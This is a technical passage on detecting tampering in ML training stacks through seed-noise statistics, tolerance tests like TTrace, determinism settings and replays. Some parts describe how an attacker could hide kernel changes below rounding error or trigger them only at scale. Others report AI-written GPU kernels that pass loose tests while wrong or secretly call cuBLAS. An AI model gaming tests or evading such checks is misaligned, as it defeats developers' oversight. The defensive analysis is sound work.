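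Larger models trained for longer are not necessarily noisier. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports variation in loss of 0.0082 nats for 300-million-parameter models trained on 200 million tokens. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), the losses of 1.5-billion-parameter models varied by 0.0002 to 0.0032 nats across three samples of data, with more variation at larger batch sizes. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), a study of Nvidia's 4-bit number format, repeated the training of an 8-billion-parameter model three times on a trillion tokens, and the held-out losses differed by at most 0.064%.

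Very short runs can be much noisier. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) used five-minute runs on a Mac mini, in which the unchanged recipe completed only 20 training steps. The standard deviation was 0.038 bits per byte, or roughly 0.1 nats per token if a token averages four bytes. It also cites a study of 693 runs of unchanged code, which estimated that a check with a single seed would count about one in seven useless changes as improvements. A developer who compares one run per stack could similarly mistake random variation for tampering.

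Benchmark scores also vary, but averaging over several tests reduces the variation. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of benchmarks, while their scores on a separate grammar test varied by 1.6 points. If *(A)iSpy*'s drop of 1 to 3 points also appeared in a small model, a few runs per stack might be enough to detect it in the benchmark average.

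But small models score at chance on many harder benchmarks, so their accuracy has little room to fall. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) tested models with 14 to 410 million parameters on eight benchmarks, and the models scored at chance on four of them. *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests choosing benchmarks on which the differences between models are large compared with the fluctuations during a single run.

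Comparing individual answers between seeds doesn't work well either. Van der Wal and colleagues trained ten seeds at each of five model sizes. Accuracy was mostly stable, but agreement between seeds on individual answers was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) likewise found that the token predictions of smaller models diverged early in training and never converged again.

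### The number of runs

Suppose each stack trains n models with different seeds, and the standard deviation between runs is s. The difference between the two average losses then has a standard error of √(2s²/n). To detect a true difference of d, a developer needs

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² s² / d²

runs per stack. Here z₁ sets the rate of false alarms and z₂ sets the *power*, which is the chance of noticing a difference of size d if it exists. For a two-sided test with 5% false alarms and 80% power, z₁ = 1.96 and z₂ = 0.84. Taking s = 0.002 and d = 0.001 nats as an illustration,

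n = 2 × 2.80² × 0.002² / 0.001² ≈ 63.

The table repeats the calculation with measured values of s.

| Small model | s, in nats | Runs per stack to detect 0.001 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative example | 0.002 | 63 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, batch size 64 | 0.00075 | 9 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, batch size 256 | 0.00318 | 159 |
| 51 million active parameters | 0.0036 | 204 |
| 300 million parameters | 0.0082 | about 1,060 |

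An effect ten times as large needs a hundredth as many runs, so about 3 runs per stack would be enough to detect 0.01 nats at Sengupta's noise level. The arithmetic in a training run is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. By that measure, even 204 runs of Sengupta's baseline model on each stack, or 408 in total, would take about 1% as much arithmetic as training OPEN-1B once.

The main weakness is the estimate of s, the standard deviation. The two figures for the 1.5-billion-parameter model come from only three runs each, so the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about half to six times the estimate. The 9 in the table could therefore be anything from 3 to about 350. Sengupta's figure is better supported, but even there, runs that share data may not be independent. Testing many quantities at once also produces more false alarms, so Sengupta widened the margin to allow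 for 15 comparisons.

The formula also assumes that the results follow a bell curve, but a run that goes wrong can fall far outside it. Two of the 50 runs that van der Wal and colleagues studied were outliers, and both had sudden spikes in the loss. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026), two of four runs that differed only in their seeds diverged, meaning that the loss rose and stayed high. However, none of the paper's models diverged on clean data with any of 20 seeds. It is therefore worth comparing how often training fails on each stack, as well as the average loss of the runs that succeed.

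### Why equal seeds help only for a while

The formula treats runs on the two stacks as independent, but mirrored runs start with the same parameters and see the same data. Much of the random variation in their final losses is therefore shared, and it cancels out when the developer subtracts one loss from the other. If the final losses of paired runs have a correlation of ρ, the developer needs only (1 − ρ) times as many runs. With ρ = 0.9, again an illustrative value, that means 7 runs instead of 63.

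Pairing runs by seed gave a steadier measurement in the 3-billion-parameter experiment. The baseline average varied by 0.5 points across seeds, but the gain from the method under test, measured within each seed, varied by only 0.2 points. Similarly, *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that loss curves from runs with the same seeds and matched effective learning rates stayed within about 0.002 to 0.003 nats of each other on average, much closer than curves from different seeds.

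However, ρ tends to fall as training goes on. Each step starts from slightly different parameters and adds new rounding errors. The differences tend to grow, and two runs with the same seed can end up almost as far apart as two runs with different seeds.

*Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) repeated eight runs with the same nominal seed, data and settings, and the losses still differed by up to 0.0029, close to the standard deviation Sengupta found between different seeds. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, changing only the initial parameters gave a standard deviation of 0.0076 nats, changing only the data order gave 0.0072, and changing both gave 0.0082. If the two sources were independent, changing both would have given about 0.0105. Almost any disturbance seems enough to produce most of the variation, and rounding may well be one such disturbance.

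The early steps are therefore the most informative for a direct comparison. A developer can also reset the accumulated difference to zero from time to time by loading the same saved state into both stacks, then compare the next few steps. Exact comparison would remove seed noise, but it requires stacks that produce the same bits.

### The 0.2-nat gap in OPEN-1B

Legitimate differences between stacks can be far larger than this noise. OPEN-1B has 1.6 billion parameters and did most of its matrix multiplications in *int8*, a format that uses 8-bit whole numbers. Gensyn trained it with RepOps, its own library of reproducible operations. For comparison, Donaghy and colleagues built the same architecture in PyTorch and trained it in BF16, with the same recipe and batch order. The gap between the two losses grew slowly, reaching about 0.2 nats after 400 billion tokens.

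A gap of this size means that the probabilities the models typically give to the right token differ by about 22%. It is 200 times the effect in the sample-size example and more than 50 times Sengupta's standard deviation. There was only one run on each side, but seed noise is very unlikely to explain the gap. Nobody had tampered with anything, as far as is known. Donaghy and colleagues present the gap as a trade-off of training in int8.

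A developer who accepts a gap of 0.2 nats as normal could easily miss sabotage that raised the loss by 0.05 nats. This is the main reason to use the same precision policy on both stacks. If the reference chip doesn't support the production format, both stacks can run the small model in a format they share, though this leaves the production format's own kernels unchecked.

The comparison also changed both the library and the precision. RepOps can run in BF16 too, and Gensyn used that mode to compare speeds. A third training run in that mode would have shown how much of the gap came from each change. The same approach would help a developer who finds an unexplained gap between two stacks.

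### What disappears when a run shrinks

Some faults depend on the size of the tensors. During development, Sengupta found that a normalisation kernel let each position in the text use information from the next token, which the model is supposed to predict. This made the loss very low but meaningless. The fault occurred only when the rows of the tensor had a particular width in bytes, and tests at smaller widths had missed it. A mirrored run with narrower layers could miss such a fault too. It may therefore be better to shrink a model by removing layers and keeping the rest at full width, so that the kernels receive tensors with the same row width as in production.

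Other faults appear only with unusual inputs. The race condition that took ByteDance engineers five days to find affected only a few rows of a table, and only for rare patterns of tokens. It first appeared at step 3,080, and at the next step it changed the loss by 0.00001. In a later run it appeared at around step 1,535. One of Sengupta's components also worked normally until some of its internal scores became extremely small, and then the gradients stopped being valid numbers.

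A small run may also be too short. Sengupta's runs lasted 300 million tokens, less than 0.3% of the number OPEN-1B had trained on when its gradients began to creep up. In the study of noisy data, larger models were more likely to diverge when the researchers added noise to the text, so sabotage of the data might ruin a large model while a small one appears to train normally.

The number of machines also affects whether a fault appears. The hardware fault at ByteDance appeared on 1,024 machines but not in a replay on 512. A random half of the cluster has an even chance of including any particular bad machine, while a mirrored run on 8 machines has a chance of less than 1%. Smaller runs also change memory pressure and the timing of operations, which can make a race condition disappear. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat a scaled-down replay as a quicker way to debug a failure that still occurs,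 and don't take a clean replay as proof that there is no fault. A developer who needs 200 small runs anyway could spread them over the whole cluster so that every machine is used, and then check each pair of runs separately, because one bad machine would hardly change the average.

Zhou and colleagues list 20 production failures. Engineers diagnosed 12 of them on fewer machines than the original job used, and 11 of those 12 showed a difference within the first two steps. They replayed the other 8 at full scale, where the first difference sometimes came only after thousands of steps. These were exact comparisons of production models, which are more sensitive than comparing the losses of small ones, and a full-scale replay doesn't prove that a smaller one would have missed the fault. Still, many ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong setting or a mishandled padding token, appear almost at once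 and can be found without a large cluster.

An attacker can set such conditions on purpose, so that malicious code runs only when the matrices are large, the run uses a certain number of GPUs, or training reaches a certain step. A developer should therefore replay some full-size production steps too.

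## Comparing results within a tolerance

A developer who compares the activations and gradients of two stacks has to decide how large a difference to accept. The usual rule, which PyTorch calls allclose, accepts a value a in place of a reference value b if

|a − b| ≤ atol + rtol × |b|,

where atol is an absolute tolerance and rtol a relative one. Tests of GPU kernels often set both to 0.01. This sounds strict, but the absolute part is far too generous for small numbers. If the right value is 0.005, the rule accepts anything from −0.00505 to 0.01505, including zero and the right size with the wrong sign. Entries in a gradient are often smaller than 0.01, and a kernel that returned all zeros for such a gradient would pass.

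A better tolerance depends on how much rounding error the computation should produce.

### Lining up the tensors

*TTrace* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares distributed training with a reference run of the same model on one GPU. Developers often compare loss curves instead, but with one known bug, the two curves took 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ by 3%. The tool found the same bug in 54 seconds from a single step.

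The first difficulty is knowing which numbers to compare. Distributed training may split one matrix among several GPUs (*tensor parallelism*) or give each GPU different layers (*pipeline parallelism*). With pipeline parallelism, each GPU numbers its own layers from zero. The developer writes short annotations describing how each tensor is divided. TTrace then gives every tensor an identifier made from the training step, the batch, the kind of tensor and the layer's name in the undivided model. It reassembles the pieces and checks for gaps and overlaps. If several GPUs should hold identical copies of a gradient but don't, TTrace reports the conflict, which can expose a missing communication step.

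Both runs start with the same parameters and receive the same inputs. When TTrace needs a random tensor, it uses a hash of the identifier as the seed, generates the whole tensor, and gives each GPU its slice. It then records one training step: the inputs and outputs of each module (a layer or part of a layer), the gradients, and the parameters after the optimizer has updated them. For a reference tensor A and its counterpart B, it computes

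relative error = ‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖,

where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If a tensor exceeds its threshold, TTrace can also overwrite the inputs of every module with matching values, so that an error in one module doesn't spread to the next.

### How much rounding error to expect

Let ε be the largest relative error from rounding one number, which is about 0.4% in BF16. This is called *machine epsilon*, though some definitions give twice this value. A fixed threshold of ε would be too strict for deep layers, because errors build up from layer to layer. Recomputing everything in FP32 isn't always possible, because some fast attention kernels support only lower-precision formats.

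A simplified version of the argument in *TTrace* shows how fast errors should grow. Suppose each layer multiplies the relative error it receives by at most C and adds new rounding error of at most cε, where c is a constant. The error after layer l then satisfies

e_l ≤ C e_(l−1) + cε.

If the input has no error, the error after L layers is at most

e_L ≤ cε (1 + C + C² + … + C^(L−1)).

If C = 1, the bound is cLε, which is 32cε for 32 layers. For the same number of layers, it rises to about 37cε if C = 1.01 and about 201cε if C = 1.1. The method therefore works only if the layers hardly amplify small disturbances.

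Jiang and colleagues prove that a newly initialised transformer layer very probably has this property, with C at most 1 + O(1/√d), where d is the layer's width, so wider layers amplify errors less. Under further assumptions about rounding, the expected relative error of the activations is then O(Lε). If the backward pass is numerically stable, the corresponding bound for the gradient of layer l's parameters is O(C^(L+1−l) ε), where C now limits how much the backward pass amplifies errors.

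The theorems' big-O bounds hide unknown constants, so they describe how errors grow but don't supply a threshold. TTrace instead gets a threshold for each tensor by running the reference twice, the second time with random changes of about ε to the inputs, and measuring how much the tensor differs between the two runs. Because the thresholds come entirely from the reference, tampering with the production stack can't loosen them.

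In BF16 tests with 128 layers, the errors in a correct distributed run were of the same order as ε. Errors from two real bugs were around 100ε, or roughly 40% under the smaller definition of ε. The estimated rounding errors also stayed small in one FP8 recipe, which still stored intermediate results in BF16. But the proof about C covers only newly initialised weights, so someone who replays a step from a later checkpoint should measure the thresholds again with that checkpoint's weights.

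### What TTrace found, and what it could miss

Jiang and colleagues reproduced 11 known bugs from Nvidia's Megatron-LM and its companion library TransformerEngine, and TTrace detected all of them. The researchers then tried different combinations of parallelism on the latest releases and found three new bugs, all of which produced wrong gradients. In one, GPUs failed to synchronise the weights of a normalisation layer. Nvidia confirmed all three and had fixed two by the time of the paper.

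Of the 14 bugs, eight were wrong calculations, four were faulty communication and two were missing communication. An attacker might also alter the stack's calculations or communication. One bug applied the wrong mask when looking up token embeddings. The error was largest in the first few layers and shrank as it passed through later, correct layers, so checking only the model's final output would have made the bug harder to see.

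But the reference usually shares its GPU kernels and chip type with the distributed run, so an altered cuBLAS could affect both equally. The reference model also has to fit on one GPU, unless the developer moves some of the work to a CPU. The gap between ε and 100ε makes accidental bugs easy to recognise, but a deliberate change could have a much smaller effect and go unnoticed.

### A change smaller than the rounding

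Suppose an altered matrix-multiplication kernel makes every result 0.1% too large. The kernel adds in FP32 and then rounds to BF16, which can change a value by up to 0.4%, so no single element looks suspicious.

The attacker has to scale the FP32 totals before this rounding, which moves about 18% of the elements to the next BF16 number. If the kernel instead multiplies the finished BF16 values by 1.001 and rounds again, every value rounds back to itself, because 0.1% is always less than half the distance to the next BF16 number.

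Now compare this tensor with one from an honest reference, and assume that the two stacks' rounding errors are independent. A typical BF16 rounding error is about 0.17%, so the ratio of two corresponding elements has a standard deviation of

σ ≈ √2 × 0.17% ≈ 0.24%.

Without tampering, the relative error of the whole tensor would also be about 0.24%. Tampering would raise it only to √(0.24² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.26%. Both errors would be within a threshold of ε.

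The average ratio is much more revealing. Over N = 1,000,000 elements, its standard error is

σ/√N ≈ 0.24% / 1,000 = 0.00024%.

The 0.1% shift is more than 400 times as large. The ratio of a single production value aᵢ to its reference value bᵢ becomes unstable when bᵢ is near zero, so Σaᵢbᵢ / Σbᵢ² is a safer estimate of the scaling factor.

This works only if the rounding errors are nearly independent. If every pair of errors has a correlation of r, the standard error is approximately σ√(1/N + r). With r = 0.05, it is about 0.05% however large the tensor is, so the 0.1% shift is no longer clear. A consistent bias is worse. If the reference chip cut off the extra digits when storing BF16 numbers, its values would be about 0.28% too small on average, nearly three times the effect of the tampering. So the developer needs to know the normal average ratio between the two stacks, ideally from a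 run on a copy known to be clean.

An attacker could also scale half of the elements up and half down, so that the overall average stays at 1. Averages over single rows, columns or blocks might still expose this. With 1,000 elements in a block, the standard error is about 0.008%, small enough to detect a 0.1% change. But each average adds another chance of a false alarm, and the attacker could choose a secret pattern of increases and decreases that cancels out in all of them.

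A uniform 0.1% scaling might do no harm anyway. Adam, for example, largely cancels a constant scaling of the gradients.

### Kernels that pass the test but are wrong

Much of the recent evidence about tolerance tests comes from GPU kernels written by AI models. Benchmarks usually run such a kernel on a few random inputs of one fixed size and use allclose to compare its outputs with those of a reference implementation.

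Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, tested this kind of check on 24 small programs, 15 correct and 9 with deliberate bugs typical of language models. The simple check passed all nine faulty ones. A stricter test, which varied the sizes and compared the results with a 64-bit reference, caught all nine and passed all 15 correct programs. After Sarkar added a correct and a faulty version of another attention kernel, the stricter test gave the same verdicts on five Nvidia GPU models.

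One faulty kernel computed softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, and was wrong for rows of 3 elements but right for rows of 256. It failed 13 of 30 tests with random sizes, but none of the 10 that used only regular sizes. Because Sarkar planted the bugs, the experiment doesn't show how common such bugs are. One bug doubled its kernel's output, which a reasonable tolerance should catch, so the simple check in this experiment may have been unusually loose.

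Tighter tolerances catch more bugs, but they still miss some and can cause false alarms. Sarkar (2026), in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, recorded the largest error in each test of correct kernels and set the tolerance at 1.5 times the 95th percentile of those errors. For one attention kernel in a 16-bit format, this reduced the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.0000229, a factor of 2,184. Across seven faulty kernels, the new tolerances raised the share of test cases that exposed a bug from 73.2% to 82.4%. They also raised false alarms from 0 to 20 in 1,882 tests of correct kernels. Many of the remaining misses may be cases where the bug has no effect at the size tested, so no tolerance would detect it.

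Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, examined 2,638 AI-written kernels that another project's tests had already accepted. For sums, they derived the tolerance

atol ≈ 4ε√N × scale,

where N is the number of terms and scale is the typical size of the values. In the worst case, rounding errors all point the same way and grow in proportion to N. Usually they partly cancel, like steps in a random walk, and grow in proportion to √N. For 4,096 terms in FP32, with values around 1, the formula gives about 0.000015, compared with 0.01 in the standard test.

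Some of their other checks need no tolerance. For example, a kernel must return the same bits in five repeated runs. If the input contains infinities or NaNs (a NaN marks an undefined result), the output must have them in the same places as the reference output.

The verifier found at least one violation in 62.1% of the kernels, and 39.5% had a violation that would fail at any tolerance. Most of this second group, 868 of 1,043 kernels, had replaced a NaN or infinity with an ordinary number. In training, a NaN is often the first visible sign of a fault, and a kernel that hides it lets the run continue with bad numbers. Some programmers might not mind the replacement, and without the check for it, the 39.5% falls to 8.7%.

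The standard test accepted 1,487 kernels that the verifier rejected, and rejected only 14 that the verifier accepted. Tightening the standard tolerance for FP32 to 0.0001 still left 1,263 kernels that only the test accepted, so most of the disagreement comes from testing too few kinds of input. Shah and Shrestha examined 31 disputed cases by hand. They judged 16 broken, 8 dependent on the choice of tolerance and 7 outside the scope of the test, which suggests the raw count overstates the problem somewhat. In a separate collection of 213 kernels, only one returned wrong values on more varied inputs.

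Li, Song and colleagues (2026) audited six such testing systems with 716 kernels in *KernelAudit*. To set a tolerance, they ran the reference in both FP32 and 64-bit arithmetic, took the 99th percentile of the differences, and multiplied it by 4. If the relative tolerance exceeded 0.001, they did not judge the kernel's numerical accuracy. Depending on the system, 51.7% to 66.9% of the accepted kernels that the audit could decide on failed it.

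Many failures in this audit had causes other than wrong answers. Some kernels called an existing library, such as cuBLAS, when the task was to write the operation from scratch. If a developer commissions a reference kernel from an AI model and the kernel secretly calls cuBLAS, its results will closely match those of cuBLAS even if cuBLAS has been tampered with. Li, Song and colleagues detect such calls by recording which kernels the GPU actually launches, and a developer could do the same before trusting a reference.

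The faults in these studies were accidental or planted for a test, and nobody tuned them to evade the stricter checks. An attacker who knows the test inputs and the tolerance could be better at evading them, which is another reason to test with tensors recorded from the real run.

### Comparing layouts and libraries

*D3* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) checks a deep learning library against itself. Its *distributed equivalence rule* requires training and inference on several processors to give output equivalent to the same work on one, however the developer divides the model and whether the processors are GPUs or CPUs. D3 generated 400 models with 10 inputs each and ran them in 77 configurations of PyTorch, then did the same in 24 configurations of TensorFlow. It compared the outputs with an absolute tolerance of 0.0005 and a relative tolerance of 0.0001.

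The comparisons produced 16,073 inconsistencies, which Wang and colleagues traced to 14 bugs. Another seven bugs caused crashes or hangs. They say that every inconsistency indicated a true bug, but that depends on what counts as a bug. Library developers had not yet confirmed five of the 14 bugs, and those five accounted for 7,003 of the inconsistencies. Two other bugs came from a normalisation layer that used only each GPU's own share of the batch. PyTorch and TensorFlow offer a synchronised version for developers who don't want this.

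One bug had reached production at a multinational company. The training code for its recommendation models summed the gradients from all GPUs instead of averaging them. With gradients G₀ and G₁ from two GPUs, the update used G₀ + G₁ instead of (G₀ + G₁)/2. When the company moved a model from 128 GPUs to 64 for continued training, the summed gradients shrank and accuracy suffered, but only after long training. The bug therefore went unnoticed until D3 compared runs on different numbers of GPUs.

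Similar tests could expose tampering in a communication library or in the code that divides a model. They would miss alterations that have the same effect in every configuration. Comparing GPU results with CPU results would catch some of these, because GPUs and CPUs use different kernels.

Comparing separate libraries covers more of the software but produces many more harmless differences. Herbold and Tunkel made 696 comparisons between implementations that should have behaved alike according to their documentation. The predicted classes differed in 457 of them (66%), though the difference was statistically significant in only 67. Of the 432 comparisons that also had numerical scores, 313 (72%) had scores that differed by 0.001 or more. They could not tell which of these differences, if any, came from bugs.

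Some differences had simple explanations. One library scored an example at 0.499 and another at 0.501, which put it in different classes. Random forests and some other methods make random choices during training, so their results vary anyway. Settings with the same purpose could also work differently. One logistic-regression program took the inverse of the regularisation strength (the size of the penalty on large parameters), where others took the strength itself. Other programs had fixed settings that their documentation didn't mention. The libraries never all had the same defaults.

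A developer who finds differences like these should correct the settings rather than widen the tolerance, because a tolerance wide enough to cover the effect of a different regularisation strength would also hide a lot of tampering.

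## Making one stack repeat its training bit for bit

A replay needs no tolerance for numerical differences if the stack can repeat its training exactly. *Determinism and reproducibility*, the guide to AMD's Primus training software, describes two levels of repeatability. Fixing the random seeds adds little overhead and makes a second run follow the same course as the first. To get identical bits, the developer must also avoid kernels that add numbers in a varying order and turn off automatic tuning, which slows training.

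AMD recommends the stricter level for debugging and validation, not for production, but a tamper check requires the production run to use it too. If a developer turns it on only for the replays, the replays will match each other but not the original run. They may also use different kernels from the original, because the deterministic mode replaces some of them.

### Random numbers and data order

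Training programs draw random numbers to set the initial parameters, to shuffle the data and, in some models, to switch off a random part of each layer. Some also round numbers at random. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of language models from DeepSeek, describes *stochastic rounding* of some gradients to BF16 before the GPUs exchange them. This rounds 257 to 256 half the time and to 258 the other half, so a different random sequence changes the arithmetic.

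In Primus, one seed covers Python, the NumPy library and PyTorch. TorchTitan, PyTorch's own library for training large models, has no seed by default, so the developer has to supply one. Python can also change the order of some collections each time it starts, and *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, a guide for the reinforcement learning library verl, includes a separate seed to prevent this.

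Two runs with the same seed can still draw different random numbers. If one run draws an extra number, perhaps for a logging feature, every later draw from that generator shifts by one place. To test for this, a developer can start the program twice, compare fingerprints of the initial parameters, and then compare the internal state of every random-number generator after a few hundred steps.

Loaders often read files with several processes at once, so the data order can vary between runs if they pass on examples as they arrive. Making the contents of each batch depend only on the seed and the step number prevents this. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes a loader that also keeps each overall batch the same when the number of GPUs changes, provided the data recipe stays fixed. Comparing fingerprints of every batch in both runs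 shows whether the order is the same.

### Atomic additions

A GPU's parallel tasks finish in an unpredictable order, but this causes variation only when the finishing order decides the order of addition. Many people blame the remaining variation on parallel execution itself, but the matrix multiplication that Thinking Machines repeated 1,000 times was just as parallel and produced identical bits every time.

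This happens with *atomic additions*. Suppose 100 processors on a GPU each hold one number, and the program needs the total. With atomic additions, each processor adds its number to a shared total as soon as it is ready. The hardware guarantees that every number is added, but not in which order. Alternatively, five processors could add 20 numbers each and store their subtotals separately, and a last step could add the five subtotals in a fixed order. Most of the work still happens in parallel, but the result no longer depends on which processor finishes first.

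According to Thinking Machines, the forward pass of a language model typically contains no atomic additions at all. The backward pass is harder, and *DeepSeek-V4* describes three repairs there:

- In attention, many processors added to the same gradients. DeepSeek gave each processor its own buffer and then summed the buffers in a fixed order.
- The model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, which sit on different GPUs. Several processors competed for places in one receiving buffer, so the tokens arrived in varying order. DeepSeek now works out the order in advance and gives each sending GPU a separate area.
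- One small matrix multiplication needs several processors to share each sum. They now write out their parts separately, and a second kernel adds the parts in a fixed order.

In PyTorch, `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` selects repeatable versions of operations and stops the program if an operation has none. NVIDIA's TAO training toolkit, as described in *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility*, instead has PyTorch print a warning and continue, so that existing training jobs don't break. The error is the better choice for exact replay, because a run that only prints warnings can still vary with deterministic mode on.

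To test an operation, the developer can save its inputs, run its forward and backward passes many times, and compare the results bit for bit. Two runs aren't enough because the processors may happen to finish in the same order both times.

### Kernel selection and scratch memory

Libraries often have several kernels for the same operation. With automatic tuning, a library times some of them on the hardware and keeps the fastest. Timings vary slightly, so the library may pick a different kernel next time. Each kernel might be repeatable by itself, but the two kernels add numbers in different orders, so their results can differ.

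The usual remedy is to turn tuning off, which for cuDNN means setting its benchmark option to false. Primus turns off two kinds of tuning and PyTorch's compiler, which AMD says can introduce race conditions through the Triton kernels it generates. A developer can check the result by logging the name of every kernel the GPU launches in two runs and comparing the logs.

cuBLAS stores intermediate results in scratch memory, called a *workspace*. When a GPU works on several streams of operations at once, the workspace available to a multiplication can vary, and cuBLAS may then choose a different method, which can change the result. To avoid this, the developer can set CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG=:4096:8, which reserves eight buffers of 4,096 kilobytes each. The developer has to set it before the program first uses cuBLAS.

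NVIDIA's toolkit sets this value only if nobody else has, so an old start-up script or an attacker could leave a different value in place. Recording the value from each running process is safer than recording the one in the configuration file. The test should repeat whole training steps with the usual amount of parallel work, because a multiplication running alone might always get the same workspace.

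### Combining gradients from many GPUs

NCCL can add up the gradients in several ways. In a *ring*, each GPU adds its numbers to a partial sum and passes it to the next. In a *tree*, groups of GPUs add up their numbers first, then combine their totals. By default, NCCL chooses a method based on factors such as message size and the connections between machines.

The deterministic modes of Primus and Nvidia's Megatron fix NCCL's communication algorithm by setting NCCL_ALGO=Ring. Nvidia's *bridge.recipes.utils.determinism_utils*, which documents the Megatron settings, also turns off the overlap between computation and tensor-parallel communication because the overlapped version uses operations that don't repeat exactly.

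TorchTitan's developers made the opposite choice. In April 2026, *Fix batch invariant mode* (wwwjn, 2026) replaced the ring with a tree, on the grounds that the ring was not deterministic. The two projects probably mean different things by "deterministic". A ring cuts a tensor into chunks and starts adding each chunk at a different GPU. With four GPUs, it might add one chunk in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and the next in the order 2, 3, 4, 1. These orders repeat exactly as long as the tensor has the same shape, but if the batch size changes, a number can land in another chunk and be added in a different order. TorchTitan's change applied to a mode that must give the same bits in training and in text generation, where the batches differ.

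DeepSeek didn't use a ring or a tree to sum the experts' gradients. Instead, each GPU receives all the contributions to its share of the gradient and adds them itself in FP32. *DeepSeek-V4* gives accuracy as the reason, since the other two methods would not have kept the running totals in full precision. Adding all the numbers on one GPU should also make it easy to keep the order of addition the same in every run.

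A good test is to save one set of gradients and have the GPUs combine it repeatedly, including after restarting the whole job. NCCL works out its connections when a job starts, so repeats within one job could miss a difference between jobs.

### Restoring a checkpoint

A replay starts from a checkpoint, which must contain everything that affects the next step. This includes the parameters, the optimizer's averages, the positions in the data and the learning-rate schedule, and the state of every random-number generator on every GPU. If training keeps an FP32 copy of the parameters alongside the BF16 ones, the checkpoint needs the FP32 copy, because its extra digits can't be recovered from the BF16 copy. Some FP8 recipes choose their scale factors based on recent steps, so their checkpoints must also include that history.

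The test starts with an uninterrupted run from step 1,000 to step 1,020 that saves a checkpoint at step 1,010. A new process then loads that checkpoint and trains to step 1,020, where the fingerprint of its complete state should match the first run's. Also comparing fingerprints immediately after loading and one step later would help distinguish an item missing from the checkpoint from a problem like the extra optimizer step that Zhou and colleagues found in one library's set-up code.

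### Operations that the switches miss

The table lists the main settings for the arithmetic. NVTE refers to Transformer Engine, Nvidia's library of kernels for language models, which also has an AMD version.

| Source of variation | Nvidia GPUs (PyTorch, Megatron) | AMD GPUs (Primus) |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic additions | torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True), NVTE_ALLOW_NONDETERMINISTIC_ALGO=0 | ROCBLAS_DEFAULT_ATOMICS_MODE=0, NVTE_ALLOW_NONDETERMINISTIC_ALGO=0 |
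| Kernel selection | cuDNN benchmark off | hipBLASLt and Primus-Turbo tuning off, TORCH_COMPILE_DISABLE=1 |
| Scratch memory | CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG=:4096:8 | None listed |
| Combining gradients | NCCL_ALGO=Ring, tensor-parallel overlap off | NCCL_ALGO=Ring |

These switches affect only the libraries that check them. AMD's version of DeepSeek-V4, for example, has custom Triton kernels that don't check either of Primus's deterministic switches. AMD trained an eight-layer version twice on artificial data and compared the printed losses. Two groups of backward-pass kernels made the losses differ. One handled the extra connections between layers, and the other computed attention using atomic additions.

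The other custom kernels repeated exactly when AMD enabled them one at a time, but AMD didn't test all the combinations. Its repeatable configuration turns them all off. It also uses a plain form of attention that stores a score for every pair of tokens, which takes so much memory that the configuration works only for short texts. AMD describes the configuration as a way to check correctness, not as a recipe for training. A developer could use it to debug the model code, but this would leave the production attention kernel unchecked.

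AMD also wrote a test that fails if someone adds a custom kernel to the source code without adding it to AMD's list. This is a sensible precaution for any stack, since one new kernel can make the whole run nondeterministic.

Comparing printed losses is a fairly weak test. A log usually shows only a few digits, and variation in the backward pass can't affect the loss until the next step, after the optimizer has changed the parameters. Comparing fingerprints of the gradients would reveal that variation immediately.

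### The backward pass of attention

Attention is usually the hardest operation to make repeatable at full speed. It lets each token use information from other tokens. The model computes a *query*, a *key* and a *value* for every token, and comparing each query with the keys determines how much of each value to use. The backward pass computes gradients for all three.

FlashAttention, the standard fast implementation, divides the keys and values into blocks and gives each block to one processor on the GPU. That processor works through the queries, also in blocks. The gradient of a key or value is a sum over queries, so one processor can add it up alone, in a fixed order. The gradient of a query is a sum over keys, which are spread over all the processors, so each processor has to add its contribution to a shared total. The fast version does this with atomic additions.

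Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, ran the same backward pass ten times and measured the largest difference in any gradient entry. It averaged 0.00024 when every token could draw on every other, and 0.00049 with *causal* attention, where a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, as in most language models. With the deterministic version, the difference was exactly zero in both cases.

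FlashAttention-3 has a deterministic mode in which processors add their contributions to each block of queries in a fixed order, starting with processor 0, then processor 1, and so on. All the processors start with the same block and finish it at about the same time, so they have to wait their turn. This waiting can cut the speed of the backward pass by more than a third.

For attention without the causal restriction, Qiang and colleagues remove the queue by starting each processor on a different block of queries. With four processors and four blocks, the schedule looks like this:

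| | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 | Time 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor 0 | Queries 0 | Queries 1 | Queries 2 | Queries 3 |
| Processor 1 | Queries 1 | Queries 2 | Queries 3 | Queries 0 |
| Processor 2 | Queries 2 | Queries 3 | Queries 0 | Queries 1 |
| Processor 3 | Queries 3 | Queries 0 | Queries 1 | Queries 2 |

No two processors work on the same queries at once. Processors 0, 3, 2 and 1 always add to the total for queries 0 in that order, and no processor has to wait.

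Causal attention is more awkward because the work is uneven. The first block of keys affects every block of queries, but the last block affects only the last queries. FlashAttention-3 goes through the queries from first to last, so the processor with the last keys has to wait for all the others to reach the last queries before it can add its only contribution.

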